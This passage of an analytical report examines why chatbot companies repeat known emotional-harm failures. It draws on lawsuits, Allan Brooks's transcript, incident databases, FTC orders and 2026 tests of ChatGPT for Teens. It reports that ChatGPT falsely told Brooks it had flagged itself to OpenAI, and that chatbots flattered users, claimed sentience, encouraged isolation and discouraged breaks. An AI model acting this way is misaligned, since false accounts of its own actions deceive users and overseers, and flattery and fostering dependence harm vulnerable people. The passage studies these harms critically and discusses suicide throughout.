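The easiest remedy is for the old employer to publish its evidence. Vallone can discuss OpenAI's figures on emotional reliance with anyone at Anthropic because OpenAI released them in October 2025. Limits on publishing therefore limit what people can usefully take with them. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, frustrated by restrictions on what his team could publish. He wrote in a farewell message that the team risked becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for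 the company. His dispute was about economic research, so it doesn't show that OpenAI hid findings about its users' well-being. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left in 2024, wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he also wanted "more freedom to publish".

New employees also need enough authority to act. The team that disliked HH was right about it but couldn't stop the release. OpenAI's Head of Preparedness is in a stronger position because the team's work feeds directly into decisions about whether and how to release models. OpenAI advertised the job with a base salary of $550,000 plus equity (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*.

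That appointment suggests that companies poach each other's safety specialists as well as their growth experts. Frontier labs compete hard for safety specialists and pay them well. But Preparedness mainly concerns catastrophic risks, and it is less clear who at these companies could stop a release because it made lonely people more dependent.

People who favour restraint may also leave the companies that most need them. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of highly advanced AI at OpenAI were still there. Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". If such people tend to join employers that already share their concerns, as Leike did, their moves will make careful companies more careful and do little for the rest. Scandinaro moved in the opposite direction, so this is at most a tendency.

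The claim that engagement methods spread more easily than safety lessons fits moves from social media firms to frontier labs better than moves between labs. OpenAI hired people from Meta to run its products and build its advertising business, where success can be measured quickly. It also hired people who understood the harm, but Quiñonero Candela and Cunningham went on to work on other subjects, and Bakalar left within a year. These are only a few prominent careers, and some of the hundreds of lesser-known former Meta employees may have quietly talked a team out of a bad idea.

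### Has a hire ever changed safety practice?

The closest case is Character.AI, which hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy shortly before it began adding most of its safeguards for teenagers. The new managers probably helped with these changes and may have drawn on experience from earlier jobs. But a grieving mother sued the company on the day it announced the first safeguards, so it might have made the changes without the new managers.

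Micah Carroll's research is better evidence that a person can carry a lesson from social media to chatbots, although he didn't do it as an employee of either kind of company. He worked on the Twitter study of engagement ranking and then on the experiment with chatbots and user feedback. OpenAI's researchers cited the experiment in March 2025, so they had its warning in published form, with evidence that anyone could check, but OpenAI still released HH a month later.

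A company can also learn from employees who have left. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should auld acquaintance be forgot*, found that semiconductor firms became more likely to cite the patents of firms that had hired their former employees. Former colleagues may keep in touch, or pay more attention to what a friend publishes. If Vallone's team at Anthropic publishes better ways to help people who depend on a chatbot, her old colleagues at OpenAI may be among the first to read them.

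## What have lawsuits, leaks and incident databases passed on?

People who change employers have to leave their old company's files behind, but lawsuits and leaks can make some of those files public. Chatbot users also have evidence, because their accounts keep every message. Other companies have so far found the most to act on in these transcripts, while incident databases contain little that newspapers hadn't already printed.

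### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI that August. According to court records quoted by PolitiFact, ChatGPT told Adam that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", but that it had seen everything and was still his friend. WKBW reported that Matthew Raine told a Senate subcommittee ChatGPT had encouraged his son to isolate himself from friends and family.

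Two of the family's allegations concern OpenAI's internal workings. The family says OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody stepped in. It also says OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into a week so that it could launch the model a day before a Google event.

If the first allegation is true, the detector worked but wasn't connected to anything that could help. Another company can check for this fault without knowing whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death, by tracing a flagged message through its own system to see who receives it. The second allegation is harder to use, since every company has to decide how much testing is enough, and proving it would take internal documents and testimony.

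OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 court filing, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use, that he had thought about suicide for years beforehand, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) added that the family had quoted "selective portions of his chats" that needed more context.

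ChatGPT may well have urged Adam 100 times to seek help while the moderation system flagged hundreds of his messages. If so, another safety lesson may be that repeating the same advice isn't enough for someone who keeps coming back. A company could limit how many times the advice is repeated before a person, or at least a different procedure, takes over.

Two legal organisations filed seven more suits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging harms that included addiction, delusions and suicide. By late February 2026, a court had combined several of the cases into a single proceeding in California, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had said they would file more, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). When one judge manages many similar cases, lawyers can compare them more easily, for example to see whether most involve the same version of the model.

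Even one user's chat history can contain such a comparison. Austin Gordon, whose suicide led to another lawsuit, began using ChatGPT in early 2023, mostly for silly stories. On Valentine's Day 2024 he told it that he loved it, to see what it would say, and it replied, "I appreciate you too." In 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-4o, he wrote about a former girlfriend. ChatGPT told him that he could keep talking to it whatever he did, and to "keep coming back here when you need", 404 Media reported. He was joking the first time and heartbroken the second, so the new model may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI could test this by giving both models the same messages.

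### What stays hidden

Much of the evidence in such cases never becomes public, partly because of settlements like Character.AI's and partly because some of it is filed under seal. In the Raine case, OpenAI gave the court the chat transcripts under seal, saying it wanted to limit how much sensitive material it cited publicly. That is reasonable for a dead teenager's private conversations, but in December 2025 the company reported that his family, who have the strongest claim to privacy, had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

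Publishing more of the chat transcripts would help outsiders, because each side in a lawsuit picks the passages that suit its case. Engineers at other companies would want to see what happened between the worst messages and whether the safeguards weakened gradually or failed all at once.

Lawsuits also leave out people whose relatives never saw the chats. Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, later discovered that ChatGPT had discussed Sophie's suicidal thoughts with her and helped to edit her suicide note. Sophie had told nobody else how she felt, according to the title of Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). If Reiley hadn't found the conversations, nobody outside OpenAI could have connected the death with a chatbot.

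Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that in October 2026 Reiley urged OpenAI to let researchers study the conversations of users who have died. She was responding to Altman, who had said that OpenAI relies on experts and that the experts are unsure how best to handle these crises. If they are unsure, they need this kind of evidence. The main objection is that the dead can't consent, and many of them confided in ChatGPT because they thought no one would read what they wrote. OpenAI could add a setting that lets users give permission in advance, but few people would probably look for it.

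### Allan Brooks and the million-word conversation

Allan Brooks survived and chose to share everything. In May 2025, Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, came to believe he had invented a formula that could break the internet. Over about three weeks and 300 hours, he and ChatGPT exchanged more than a million words, and he broke free with help from a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

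Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, read the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. He tested it with classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had published in March 2025 after their study of emotional attachment. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" with the user and more than 90% for affirming that he was unique, according to Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

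These percentages need a baseline from ordinary conversations. ChatGPT also agrees with people who ask it about gardening, usually because they are right. If the same classifier flagged 60% of its messages to gardeners, 85% would be less striking. OpenAI could probably calculate the baseline from the conversations it classified for its own study. But a person who gets near-constant agreement for 300 hours should stand out whatever the normal rate is.

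Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Zeff noted that OpenAI had called the joint research a first step and hadn't committed to using the classifiers on live conversations. It isn't clear whether the company was running them when Brooks was chatting. The Raines allege a similar gap, although in their case the detector was supposedly running at the time.

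When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he told it to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the matter, and later that it had submitted "multiple critical flags". It had no way of doing this. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) calls ChatGPT's insistence that it had reported itself one of the most painful parts of the transcript to read. ChatGPT was so convincing that Adler, who had spent four years at OpenAI, asked the company whether it had given ChatGPT this ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

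A false promise like this can keep a safety lesson from reaching the company, because a user who thinks he has reported a problem may not report it again. Brooks did try again. He wrote to OpenAI's support team about "a severe psychological impact" and offered to share the transcripts. Support replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him. He asked for someone from trust and safety or the legal team, and got a general message about chatbots' errors. A third attempt, with files of excerpts, was no more successful.

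Lantern, the fictional companion app, discovered its problem because a support worker read three similar emails. One OpenAI user diagnosed the failure himself, but it still took an outsider to write it up. Adler sympathises with OpenAI, given how many messages it receives and how few support workers are trained for people in crisis. But the company only needed its support workers to recognise a report of psychological harm and pass it on, not to act as counsellors.

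Adler proposed a remedy for each part of the failure:

| What went wrong | What Adler proposed |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT claimed that it had reported itself | Give the model an up-to-date list of its features, and regularly test whether it describes them honestly |
| Support staff answered a report of harm with advice on settings | Staff support teams so that they can handle such reports |
| Three weeks of agreement set off no response | Use safety classifiers in practice, and search conversations by concept to find similar cases |
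| One conversation kept growing | Nudge users to start new chats, and be slower to ask follow-up questions in long ones |

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which supports the last remedy. The remedy also fits Brooks's escape, since Gemini had not been involved in the previous three weeks.

OpenAI replied that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. Its break reminders and automatic switch to another model in sensitive conversations resemble what Adler wanted, though OpenAI may have planned both before it read his analysis. Any other chatbot company could try all four remedies without access to OpenAI's files, so his analysis offers a more complete lesson than anything the Raine case has yet produced.

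### Nineteen more sets of chats

One transcript can't show whether ChatGPT treated Brooks unusually. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people whom chatbots had reportedly harmed, an average of more than 20,000 per person. Many of the 19 came from a support group.

The researchers wrote descriptions of 28 things to look for, such as a user's suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim to be conscious. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then labelled the messages. To check its work, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves. The model's agreement with them was 0.57, compared with 0.61 among the researchers, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model was about as reliable as another person, but because people often disagree about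 such messages, the totals are more reliable than any single label.

More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations tended to continue much longer after a message expressing romantic interest or friendship.

That last result matters to any company that counts long conversations as a success, as Chai did. If declarations of affection keep people talking, training a chatbot for longer conversations will teach it to declare affection. But people who are already absorbed may also be more likely to talk about love, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge. A company could test whether the declarations keep people talking by stopping its chatbot from making them to a randomly chosen half of its users and comparing how long each half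 stays.

The study can't show how common such spirals are. People volunteered because they felt a chatbot had harmed them or a relative, and the researchers left out conversations with no sign of delusions. But the researchers published their descriptions and software, so a company can apply both to its own records, including the ordinary conversations that nobody sends to a support group.

### Who reads the disturbing chats at OpenAI?

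In an August 2025 post about helping people in crisis, OpenAI described how it reviews worrying conversations. When its systems detected someone planning to harm others, they sent the conversation to a small trained team that could ban the account. If the team judged the threat to be imminent, OpenAI might tell the police. It did not refer suicidal users to the police, out of respect for their privacy. It relied on ChatGPT to direct them to a crisis line.

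The summary of the Pulitzer Center's late 2026 investigation, *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that has millions of messages to go through and can't keep up. One of the group's readers, Sarah, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living.

Michigan Public calculated from OpenAI's figures that more than 1.35 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in their chats. If one reviewer could assess 100 people a day, five days a week, OpenAI would need about 2,700 reviewers for this group. The rate of 100 a day is a guess, but a tiny team could not come close to assessing everyone. Software has to choose which conversations reviewers see, so its mistakes matter at least as much as the reviewers' judgement.

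Leaked documents described by Cox (2026) in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* revealed that OpenAI also had people reading users' prompts, some of them very personal, to improve its models. OpenAI could learn a good deal about harm from these readers if they had an easy way to alert the safety team when they came across someone in danger. It would also have to tell users more plainly that people may read what they write.

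Reviewing a conversation is only useful if the company then takes the right action. In 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. It had considered telling the police but decided the case didn't meet its threshold. A ban enforces the company's rules, but it doesn't warn anyone else, and it stops the company from seeing what the person is planning.

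A lower threshold for reporting users to the police could also cause harm. Suppose a company's system flags 10,000 worrying accounts in a year, and ten of those users would go on to attack someone. If the company reported them all, 9,990 reports would send the police to someone who was not going to attack anyone, and some of those people would be in a mental health crisis. Alex Taylor, a ChatGPT user with serious mental illness, had told the chatbot he meant to provoke the police into shooting him. His father called the police, hoping they would take his son for a psychiatric evaluation. Nolan writes that officers shot Taylor dead when he reportedly charged at them with a knife. A company could reduce this danger by sending some cases to specialists in threat assessment or mental health instead.

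Sorting users into those who may hurt themselves and those who may hurt others can also miss signs that someone may do both. Mother Jones (2026) obtained the chat logs of a man in a mass-shooting case, who had been lonely and suicidal in the months before. A system that treated him only as a suicide risk might have shown him a crisis line without checking whether he might hurt others.

The magazine's reporter also spoke to professionals who try to stop such attacks. They described dangerous cases in which a chatbot's tactical advice and fawning encouragement had sped up a user's plans, but someone intervened before any violence occurred. Tangermann counts two mass shootings whose perpetrators used ChatGPT extensively in their planning. The interrupted cases may be at least as instructive as the shootings, because the interventions worked.

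### What incident databases collect

Public databases could in principle bring all these cases together. A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a link to a published report, and editors check submissions, group reports about the same event and record which companies were involved and who was allegedly harmed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses software to search the news and sort events into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could have.

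The AI Incident Database's page *ChatGPT users*, which covers people harmed as users of ChatGPT, lists Adam Raine's death as Incident 1192. It also includes an entry from 2022 about people who easily got round ChatGPT's content filters. The database had collected 11 reports on the filters and nine on the death, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how serious an incident is.

The OECD's automated labels can also conflict with the entries they describe. The OECD entry *Chinese Propagandists Use ChatGPT for Anti-Tariff Influence Campaigns in US* (2026) repeats OpenAI's judgement that the campaigns had minimal impact, yet the software classified the event as an incident that harmed communities. The OECD publishes the reason for each label, so a reader can spot the inconsistency, but a researcher who only counted incidents would include this event.

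Both databases depend on published reports, so they probably hold at most a small fraction of the emotional harm that chatbots do. According to Nolan, researchers had found at least 17 reported cases by October 2025 of people who developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots. The New York Times found nearly 50 mental health crises. Lists built from press reports should therefore contain dozens of such cases, or perhaps hundreds if they include suicides and companion apps.

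The true number could be far larger. OpenAI's 2025 estimate for possible psychosis or mania works out at about 560,000 users a week. Most of them might have been ill without ChatGPT. But if it made matters worse for only one in a thousand, that would be 560 people a week, more than ten times as many as The Times found. Moore and colleagues cite a study that searched psychiatrists' notes rather than press reports and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role.

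A typical entry also lacks the details most useful for preventing the next case. It seldom includes how many other users saw the same behaviour, since only the company could count them, and it usually omits which change to the model caused the problem and what fixed it. Near misses are mostly absent because an averted disaster rarely becomes news, even though the OECD's category of hazards could include them. Brooks's case might also have stayed out of the databases if he hadn't spoken to a reporter.

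Companies' own statistics fill only some of these gaps. Georgetown Law (2025) pointed out that OpenAI did not describe in detail how it had identified worrying conversations, did not promise regular updates, and warned that later figures might not be comparable. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, has argued that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. OpenAI's figures only partly fit that argument. An estimate of more than a million suicidal users a week does not obviously reflect well on the company, but OpenAI published it alongside claims of improvement.

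### What governments have demanded

Public authorities can demand information that companies would not volunteer. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots: Alphabet (Google's parent), Character.AI, Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they make money from engagement, approve characters, and test for harm before and after release.

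The list covers companion apps, social media firms and frontier labs, so the companies' answers to the FTC would let it make a comparison that none of them can make alone. The FTC could see, for instance, whether Meta already had a test that Character.AI added after a death. A safety engineer at any of the seven companies would learn a lot from the others' answers, but the companies did not send them to each other.

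The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its earlier investigation of OpenAI, which Fortune (2023) reported in July of that year, examined whether the company had broken consumer protection law, including by publishing false information. The commission issued further subpoenas to AI companies in 2026. What companies hand over normally stays confidential unless the investigation leads to a court case or a public settlement.

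In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers asking for safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Several states later subpoenaed OpenAI about user safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). New Mexico's case against Meta is an encouraging precedent because it ended in a long public ruling that described the company's internal research on teenagers.

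An FTC study can also end in a detailed public report, but that may take years. The commission sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. At that pace, a report on companion chatbots would appear in mid-2029, more than three years after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

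## Why do known failures come back?

The public already knows a good deal about what goes wrong with chatbots, so the companies don't need to wait for a government report. Yet tests in 2026 found several of these failures in current products, including a product that OpenAI had just redesigned to protect teenagers.

### What the 2026 tests found

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares how three chatbots respond to people in distress. It uses 145 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, and 386 from a study in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to a research chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A language model labelled each message by type, such as distress from the user or advice from the chatbot. The researchers then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of response.

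When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to offer practical help, and 30 points more likely than Replika, which mostly asked questions. Character.AI had no typical response, probably because its users talk to many different characters. These are differences in style, and the user groups also differ, so the comparison doesn't show that one company repeated another's mistake.

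More worryingly, GPT-4.1 became about 8 points less likely each week to answer inner distress with a question, a drop of roughly 25 points by the fourth week. It set more limits and referred people elsewhere more often, but it rarely challenged what they said. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken within a long conversation, and this related problem developed across several separate conversations. The research chatbot ran with minimal instructions, so ChatGPT itself may behave differently.

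OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which belongs to the non-profit Common Sense Media, had tested teenagers' accounts in the weeks before and repeated the same prompts afterwards. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. ChatGPT answered those 201 as follows on accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

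| What the answer contained | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any of these, or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT got better at sending teenagers to an adult they trust and worse at telling them where else to get help. The new teen features may not have caused all the differences between July and September, because the underlying model may also have changed. Clinicians judged much of the advice sound. ChatGPT also refused explicit sexual role-play and generally didn't explain how to self-harm, whereas OpenAI's GPT-3 had sometimes given a tester detailed guidance on such subjects in 2020.

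Some of the failures were already known. When a tester told ChatGPT that friends thought the tester talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me", the same reply it had given before the launch. Break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, and never in three-hour sessions that testers had split across several chats. ChatGPT also interrupted a supposed teenager who was hearing voices and hadn't slept for four days to ask which of two answers the user preferred. OpenAI was still collecting these votes from someone who appeared to be psychotic, although it had learned in 2025 that they can teach a model to flatter.

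Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI disputed the findings, replying that most of this testing may have ended before the parental controls became active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The controls take about three hours to become active, but the institute found that some of the accounts had been linked for longer. Parents did receive alerts for accounts with weeks of troubling conversations. Those alerts came within an hour, whereas before the launch they had taken three hours and three days.

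Using an adult account, the testers also told ChatGPT repeatedly over seven days that they were 13, but the account never switched to the teen version. OpenAI says its age prediction can take two weeks, Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids*. OpenAI also said its own data showed more hotline messages for under-18s during the period. Both sides may be right, because ChatGPT offered crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that didn't need them, and such messages could raise OpenAI's total.

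Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies, so it isn't fully independent, but if anything that funding would give it a reason to be lenient.

Other companies' products have similar faults. Common Sense Media (2025) found in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but still missed other mental health conditions. Two months later, Common Sense Media (2026) criticised xAI's Grok, which offers AI companions, for failing to identify users under 18. Almost three years earlier, Italy's regulator had found that Replika had no age check.

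### Do companies in other industries learn from each other's accidents?

Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, studied the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. A railroad learned more from its own experience when its accident rate was close to the level it aspired to. When the rate moved away from that level, the railroad learned less from its own accidents and more from those of other railroads.

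*My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025), a later study of the same industry and period, found that railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own, through outside investigators' recommendations and regulation. The risk of train accidents fell by 70% over about 25 years, according to *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018), a review of the research. That figure covers every cause of improvement, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from learning from other railroads' accidents.

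Railroads don't always learn from accidents, though. Carrier Management (2026) describes a cycle in which the industry opposed safety rules, the regulator failed to act and another disaster followed. Investigators partly blamed badly worn rail for a 1980 derailment in Kentucky that forced about 6,500 people to leave their homes. Track defects still contribute to about a quarter of rail accidents.

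*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examined more than 4,600 space launches between 1957 and 2004, over 400 of which failed. It found that organisations improved after their own and others' failures, but found no clear improvement after successes, according to the passages quoted in Winnipeg Agilist's *Celebrate failure part 1* (2012). After a year, organisations still had 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes, as strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports. At those rates, they would have about 70% and 4% left after three years.

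This could be a problem for safety rules, because a rule that works produces only successes, and people may forget why they need it.

The launch figures may be misleading, however. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* criticises the method used in both the railroad and the launch research, which predicts the next outcome from running totals of past successes and failures. Suppose every rocket launch has the same 1% chance of failing, and we group the launches by how many failures came before them. Each group is a run of successes that ends in a failure, because the launch after a failure starts a new group. The failure always comes after the largest number of successes in its group, so the method makes past successes appear to increase the chance of failure. Since the overall failure rate isn't rising, the method offsets this by making past failures appear to make the next launch safer.

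When the critics tested the method on 1,000 sets of random data, it usually found statistically significant learning where none had taken place. They then applied a better method to liver transplants and found no direct evidence that surgical teams learned from failure. They didn't recalculate the railroad and launch results, so those may still be correct.

This flaw matters less for learning from others, because a railroad's own derailment doesn't add to its count of other railroads' accidents. But the critics also showed that running totals can make chance patterns look significant, which could affect any estimate based on them.

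Chatbot companies have a harder task in any case. Everyone can see a derailment, and rival railroads run similar trains on similar track.

### Nobody was looking for the harm

Barbara Levitt and James March argued in *Organizational Learning* (1988) that organisations turn experience into routines and judge that experience against their targets. A company will therefore tend to repeat whatever appeared to meet its targets, even if it also caused harm that nobody measured.

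When OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter users, it had no release test for sycophancy and wasn't searching conversations for signs of distress. Once it began to test for emotional reliance, its results improved quickly.

Something similar may have happened with ChatGPT for Teens. After the launch, its answers were about half as long, and the share of crisis answers that contained a question fell from nearly 100% to 13%. Many of the missing questions had been safety checks, such as asking whether the teenager felt faint. OpenAI may have wanted shorter answers and not checked what they left out.

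The explanation doesn't work for Instagram, because Meta's researchers had measured problematic use and lost sleep among teenagers. The company continued to rely on engagement to rank the posts teenagers saw.

### Numbers outweighed judgement

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but each time the shuttle returned safely, and they came to regard the damage as normal. The night before the disaster, some of them feared that cold weather would make the seals fail, but they couldn't prove it with their data, and managers approved the launch.

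NASA overlooked a warning before it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Insulation had broken off during an Atlantis flight and damaged a booster, but NASA did little to follow up because the mission succeeded, according to *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010).

OpenAI's testers were in much the same position as the Challenger engineers. They felt that something was off about the new model, but the A/B test showed that users liked it.

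An A/B test can also miss a gradual decline, because it usually compares a new version only with the current one. If each of five updates made a chatbot 3% more flattering, every test would show only a small change, but the last version would be about 16% more flattering than the one before the first update. Altman attributed ChatGPT's flattery to more than one update.

Facebook's staff had data supporting their change to the ranking, but Zuckerberg wouldn't accept a material loss of interaction. A company's target metric can therefore outweigh other data as well as people's judgement.

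### Competition shortened the time to act

Dahlin and colleagues cite research in which overworked hospital teams learned less from their errors, partly because they had no time to think about them. Competition could have the same effect on a company that is rushing to release a product.

Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a week to beat Google. If the family can prove it, that would be direct evidence that competition cut safety testing short. ChatGPT for Teens may also have come out too soon, since some of the promised features arrived more than four weeks after the announcement. Tom Siegel, who heads the institute that tested it, told Fried that it felt more like "a marketing announcement" than finished engineering. But he is a critic of the product, and companies often release features gradually.

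Lack of time can't explain the slowest responses. Facebook had already made a ranking change for some subjects, but it took nearly a year and a half to start expanding its tests of that change. OpenAI kept the version before its April update for months, although that version also flattered people. Competition may have made OpenAI less willing to give up the version's technical strengths, even with plenty of time to think.

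### Fear of liability kept findings secret

People report fewer errors when they expect punishment. Blame can also hide the real cause. Dahlin and colleagues give an example from industry in which investigators had blamed operators for 70% to 80% of accidents, but the share fell to 30% to 40% when the accidents were re-examined.

When a chatbot company blames operator error, it is blaming the user. In the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, OpenAI argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms. A company is entitled to defend itself, and Adam may have broken the terms. But staff who come to believe that a death was the user's fault have less reason to look for a fault in the product.

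Court seals and settlements keep evidence from other companies, but we rarely know whether fear of liability stops a company from publishing something. Google's executives, for example, heard a warning about emotional dependence in 2022 that took eight months to reach the public.

Secrecy explains little about OpenAI's sycophantic April update, because researchers had already published their work on sycophancy. It also can't explain why Meta ignored what it knew about teenagers when it wrote its chatbot rules. And lawsuits don't always silence a company. OpenAI published estimates of how many of its users were suicidal two months after the Raine family sued it, and Character.AI added most of its safeguards under legal pressure.

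### The company thought itself a different kind of business

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that a company can recognise and use outside knowledge only if it already knows something related. It also needs departments that talk to each other, because an expert in one team may be no help to another. *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), by European safety researchers at ESReDA, lists "self-centeredness" among the symptoms of an organisation that fails to learn.

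OpenAI's staff had seen Replika's distressed users in 2020, and the company's own trial had found that people with experience of companion apps became more dependent on ChatGPT. OpenAI still removed GPT-4o abruptly, much as Luka had removed erotic role-play from Replika. Meta likewise had years of research on teenagers when it allowed its chatbots to flirt with them. Decision-makers at both companies may have thought the earlier research was about a different kind of product, but this is only an inference, since no public document records anyone at either company saying so.

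Luka, the maker of Replika, repeated its own mistake. Users were distraught in 2020 when it began charging for erotic messages, and three years later it removed erotic role-play without warning. This is hard to explain as a company assuming that another product's experience didn't apply to its own, because both changes were to Replika.

### The people who knew had left

Levitt and March pointed out that routines can long outlast the people who created them. The reasons for a routine are easier to lose, as OpenAI's ban on erotica shows. Steven Adler, who led product safety when the company introduced the ban, had left by the time Altman announced that it would end.

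Even more knowledge can be lost when a whole company disappears. Dahlin and colleagues describe a study in which banks learned more from other banks' near failures than from actual ones. A bank that survives can explain how it recovered, but people soon forget one that fails. The industry may therefore learn more from OpenAI's withdrawn update than from the failure of Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, because OpenAI stayed in business and wrote a postmortem.

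Staff departures don't explain the update, because the people who recognised the flattery worked at OpenAI and told their colleagues. At Facebook, Anna Stepanov took her team's proposal directly to Zuckerberg. Losing staff seems to matter more for old lessons, since someone still at the company can usually explain recent ones.

### Perhaps the lessons weren't clear

All six explanations assume that the companies had a clear lesson and failed to follow it, but a reasonable person could doubt some of the lessons. Facebook's survey found that its new ranking had no effect on general well-being, and OpenAI's trial couldn't show that heavy use of ChatGPT caused harm.

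Many people also like a warm chatbot, and the users who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o felt the company was taking away something good. If ChatGPT became colder, some lonely people might move to an app with fewer safeguards. Even experts disagree about what a chatbot should say. The institute wants ChatGPT to name a hotline in every serious case, but Chu and colleagues cite research that found answers full of referrals make people less motivated to seek help.

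Alerts to parents can do harm too. The institute's testers played characters including Amara, a suicidal 14-year-old with an abusive father. In one message, Amara wrote, "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now." The alert that the testers expected might endanger a real girl in that position.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose ten million teenagers use a chatbot in a given week and 0.15% of them, or 15,000, are in a crisis. A detector that finds 90% of those teenagers and wrongly flags 1% of the others would send 13,500 correct alerts and almost 100,000 false ones, so many parents would start to ignore the alerts.

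A company can reduce false alarms by waiting for several warning signs, which might be why ChatGPT seemed to alert parents only after weeks of troubling conversations. With this approach, though, nobody may notice the first time a teenager asks for help.

Doubts like these probably best explain the slow progress on warmth and parental alerts, where protecting some users makes the product worse for others. They are less convincing when a safeguard has little downside. Facebook lost no engagement when it stopped rewarding angry reactions, and OpenAI could easily have tested a break reminder. A company doesn't need more research to forbid its chatbots to flirt with children, or to stop asking someone who hears voices to compare two answers.

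### How the explanations fit the cases

In the table below, evidence is direct if a document or a participant's account shows that the factor influenced the company's decision. It is indirect if the circumstances only suggest this, and absent if public sources give no sign of it or contradict it. ChatGPT for Teens isn't included because outsiders know too little about how OpenAI developed it.

All the direct evidence comes from Facebook and OpenAI, where documents or employees' accounts became public. "Absent" may therefore mean only that no such evidence has become public. This is especially likely for competition and fear of liability, because managers have good reason not to put either in writing.

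| Case | Nobody looked | Numbers outweighed judgement | Competition | Fear of liability | Different business | People had left | Unclear or costly lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
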